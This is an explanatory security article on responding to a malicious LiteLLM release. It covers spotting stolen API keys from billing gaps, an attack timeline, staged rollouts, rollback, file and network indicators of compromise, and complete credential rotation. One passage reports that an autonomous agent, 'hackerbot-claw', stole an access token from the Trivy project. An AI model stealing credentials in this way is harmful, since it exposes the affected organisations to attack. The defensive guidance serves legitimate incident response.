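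Unusual spending can reveal a stolen provider key, but it appears in the provider's usage figures, not in the company's gateway logs. A thief uses the key from another computer, so the requests never pass through the gateway. If the gateway recorded 41,000 requests in a day and the provider charged for 58,000, somebody else probably made the other 17,000.

The same alert can catch accidental faults. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, an update in July raised some teams' spending for six days. The only symptoms were higher bills and a drop in the share of requests that could reuse earlier work, from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%. An alert for any hour that cost twice the usual amount could have revealed the problem on the first day.

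### How quickly thieves use stolen keys

Martin reports that Wiz found the October attacker trying stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload, which gives the company a rough deadline for responding.

| Time on October 21 (UTC) | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | The malicious release appears on PyPI | 4 h 30 min |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it | Just over 3 h |
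| 13:23 | PyPI stops distributing it | 2 h 47 min |
| 13:41 | Socket publishes its warning | 2 h 29 min |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM removes the last images | 1 h 50 min |
| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen logins | None |

A company that learned of the attack from Socket had about two and a half hours to cancel its keys, from 6:41 to 9:10 a.m. in California. A team there that started work at nine would have had ten minutes.

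The real deadline may have been earlier, since Wiz could see only some of the victims. A sensible target would be to cancel the provider keys and cloud logins within an hour of a credible alarm, at any time of day. This requires someone on call with authority to act before the investigation is complete, and a script that replaces the keys. The company should rehearse the procedure, because an untested script may fail.

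Short-lived credentials also help. A one-hour cloud credential stolen at noon would have expired before 16:10. The malware could have stolen a new one every hour, but only while it was still running and able to send data out.

### Gradual release

After testing a new version, a company can still limit the effect of a mistake by releasing the version to a few customers first. Suppose the assistant answers 2,000 questions a day and sends 5% of them to the new version. If that version mishandles one question in 100, the chance of at least one failure is 63% on the first day and 95% within three days. The company should compare the new version's refusals, errors, costs and refused connections with the old version's, and expand the release only if they look normal.

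Some faults appear only after a while. In February 2026, a change to LiteLLM made its gateway close connections it was still using. By default, this happened only after ten minutes or once the gateway had stored 200 connections and similar items, so a five-minute trial could have missed it. Other faults, like the one behind the September outage, appear only under unusual conditions.

Gradual release offers little protection against theft, because a malicious version can steal every key on the first server that runs it. Giving that server its own provider key and database login helps, because the company can cancel them without interrupting the other servers if the first is compromised.

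Urgent security fixes can't wait three days. SC Media's *litellm exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via sql injection bug* shows how little time a company may have to install a fix once a flaw is public. In such cases, the company might try the new version with a few customers for an hour and then install it everywhere.

### Rollback

To undo an upgrade quickly, the company has to keep everything the old version needs, including the container image (identified by its digest), the prompt and the tool descriptions. If the upgrade changed the embedding model, the company should also keep the old vectors until it trusts the new version. A new release may also change how a database stores its records, which may leave the old release unable to read them.

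If the provider has retired the old snapshot of the hosted model, the company can't restore it and has to choose another model or switch off the feature that went wrong. For example, the company could let the assistant keep answering questions about bills but stop it from emailing copies.

Rolling back a component fixes its behaviour but doesn't recover stolen keys. After an attack, the company should also rebuild the image from a known clean version instead of repairing the running one. Cornelißen gives the same advice for machines that ran LiteLLM 1.107.0.

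### Finding affected machines

Bills of materials and saved image digests show where the company installed a malicious release. They may miss a programmer's laptop, so the company also has to search the machines themselves. Checking the installed version with pip would have started the October malware. Cornelißen instead recommends using the operating system's file search to look for `cook.pth`, `sitecustomize.py` and a folder named `litellm-1.107.0.dist-info`. The background program also kept a file called `remote_code_loader.lock` in the temporary files folder.

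Network and cloud logs can show what the malware did. Signs include connections to `www.litellm.dev` and requests from Python to the metadata service. The malware also checked whether the machine's AWS credentials were valid, which leaves a `GetCallerIdentity` entry in the account's log. LiteLLM also advised customers to check whether anyone had used those credentials from outside their own systems.

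Restarting a container can delete malware's files, so a search that finds none doesn't prove that the machine is safe. The log of outbound connections is more reliable if the company stores it on another machine. If the log shows that the network blocked every suspicious connection and DNS lookup, the malware probably didn't send out any keys. The company should still replace them, because the malware may have used a permitted host, and replacing keys does much less harm than leaving stolen ones in use.

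### Replacing every reachable key

The company should disconnect the affected machine and save a copy of its disk as evidence before replacing anything. Podala Narasimha recommends preparing a single action that cancels an agent's identity, stops it, cuts its network access and ends its sessions with the gateway. The company should then create the new keys on a clean machine, because malware on the affected one could steal them too.

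For the support assistant, the keys to replace include the provider keys, the database password, the mail login and the server's cloud login. For a LiteLLM gateway server, they also include the master key, the keys issued to users and every provider key in the database. If a programmer's laptop was affected, their server keys, browser passwords and accounts with AI coding tools also need replacing. Cancelling a cloud login may not cancel the temporary logins already made from it, so those need to be dealt with separately.

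The company has to replace every key on the list quickly, because a thief who still has one working key may be able to use it to get the new ones. The security company SOCRadar traces the March attack on LiteLLM to a replacement that was not done all at once. In late February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project. Aqua Security replaced the affected credentials in stages, and TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish the altered scanner.

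LiteLLM made a similar mistake by never revoking the master key, but in October it went much further. Jensen and Wang write that the company traced every token the attacker could have reached, then decided to revoke every other token too, across all internal systems and suppliers. It also removed every account from its GitHub organization except one that it was sure the attacker had not touched.

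Creating a new key doesn't always cancel the old one, and a note to cancel it later is easy to forget. After replacing each key, the billing company should try the old one and confirm that the service rejects it. LiteLLM would have discovered that its master key still worked if it had run a test like this in May.
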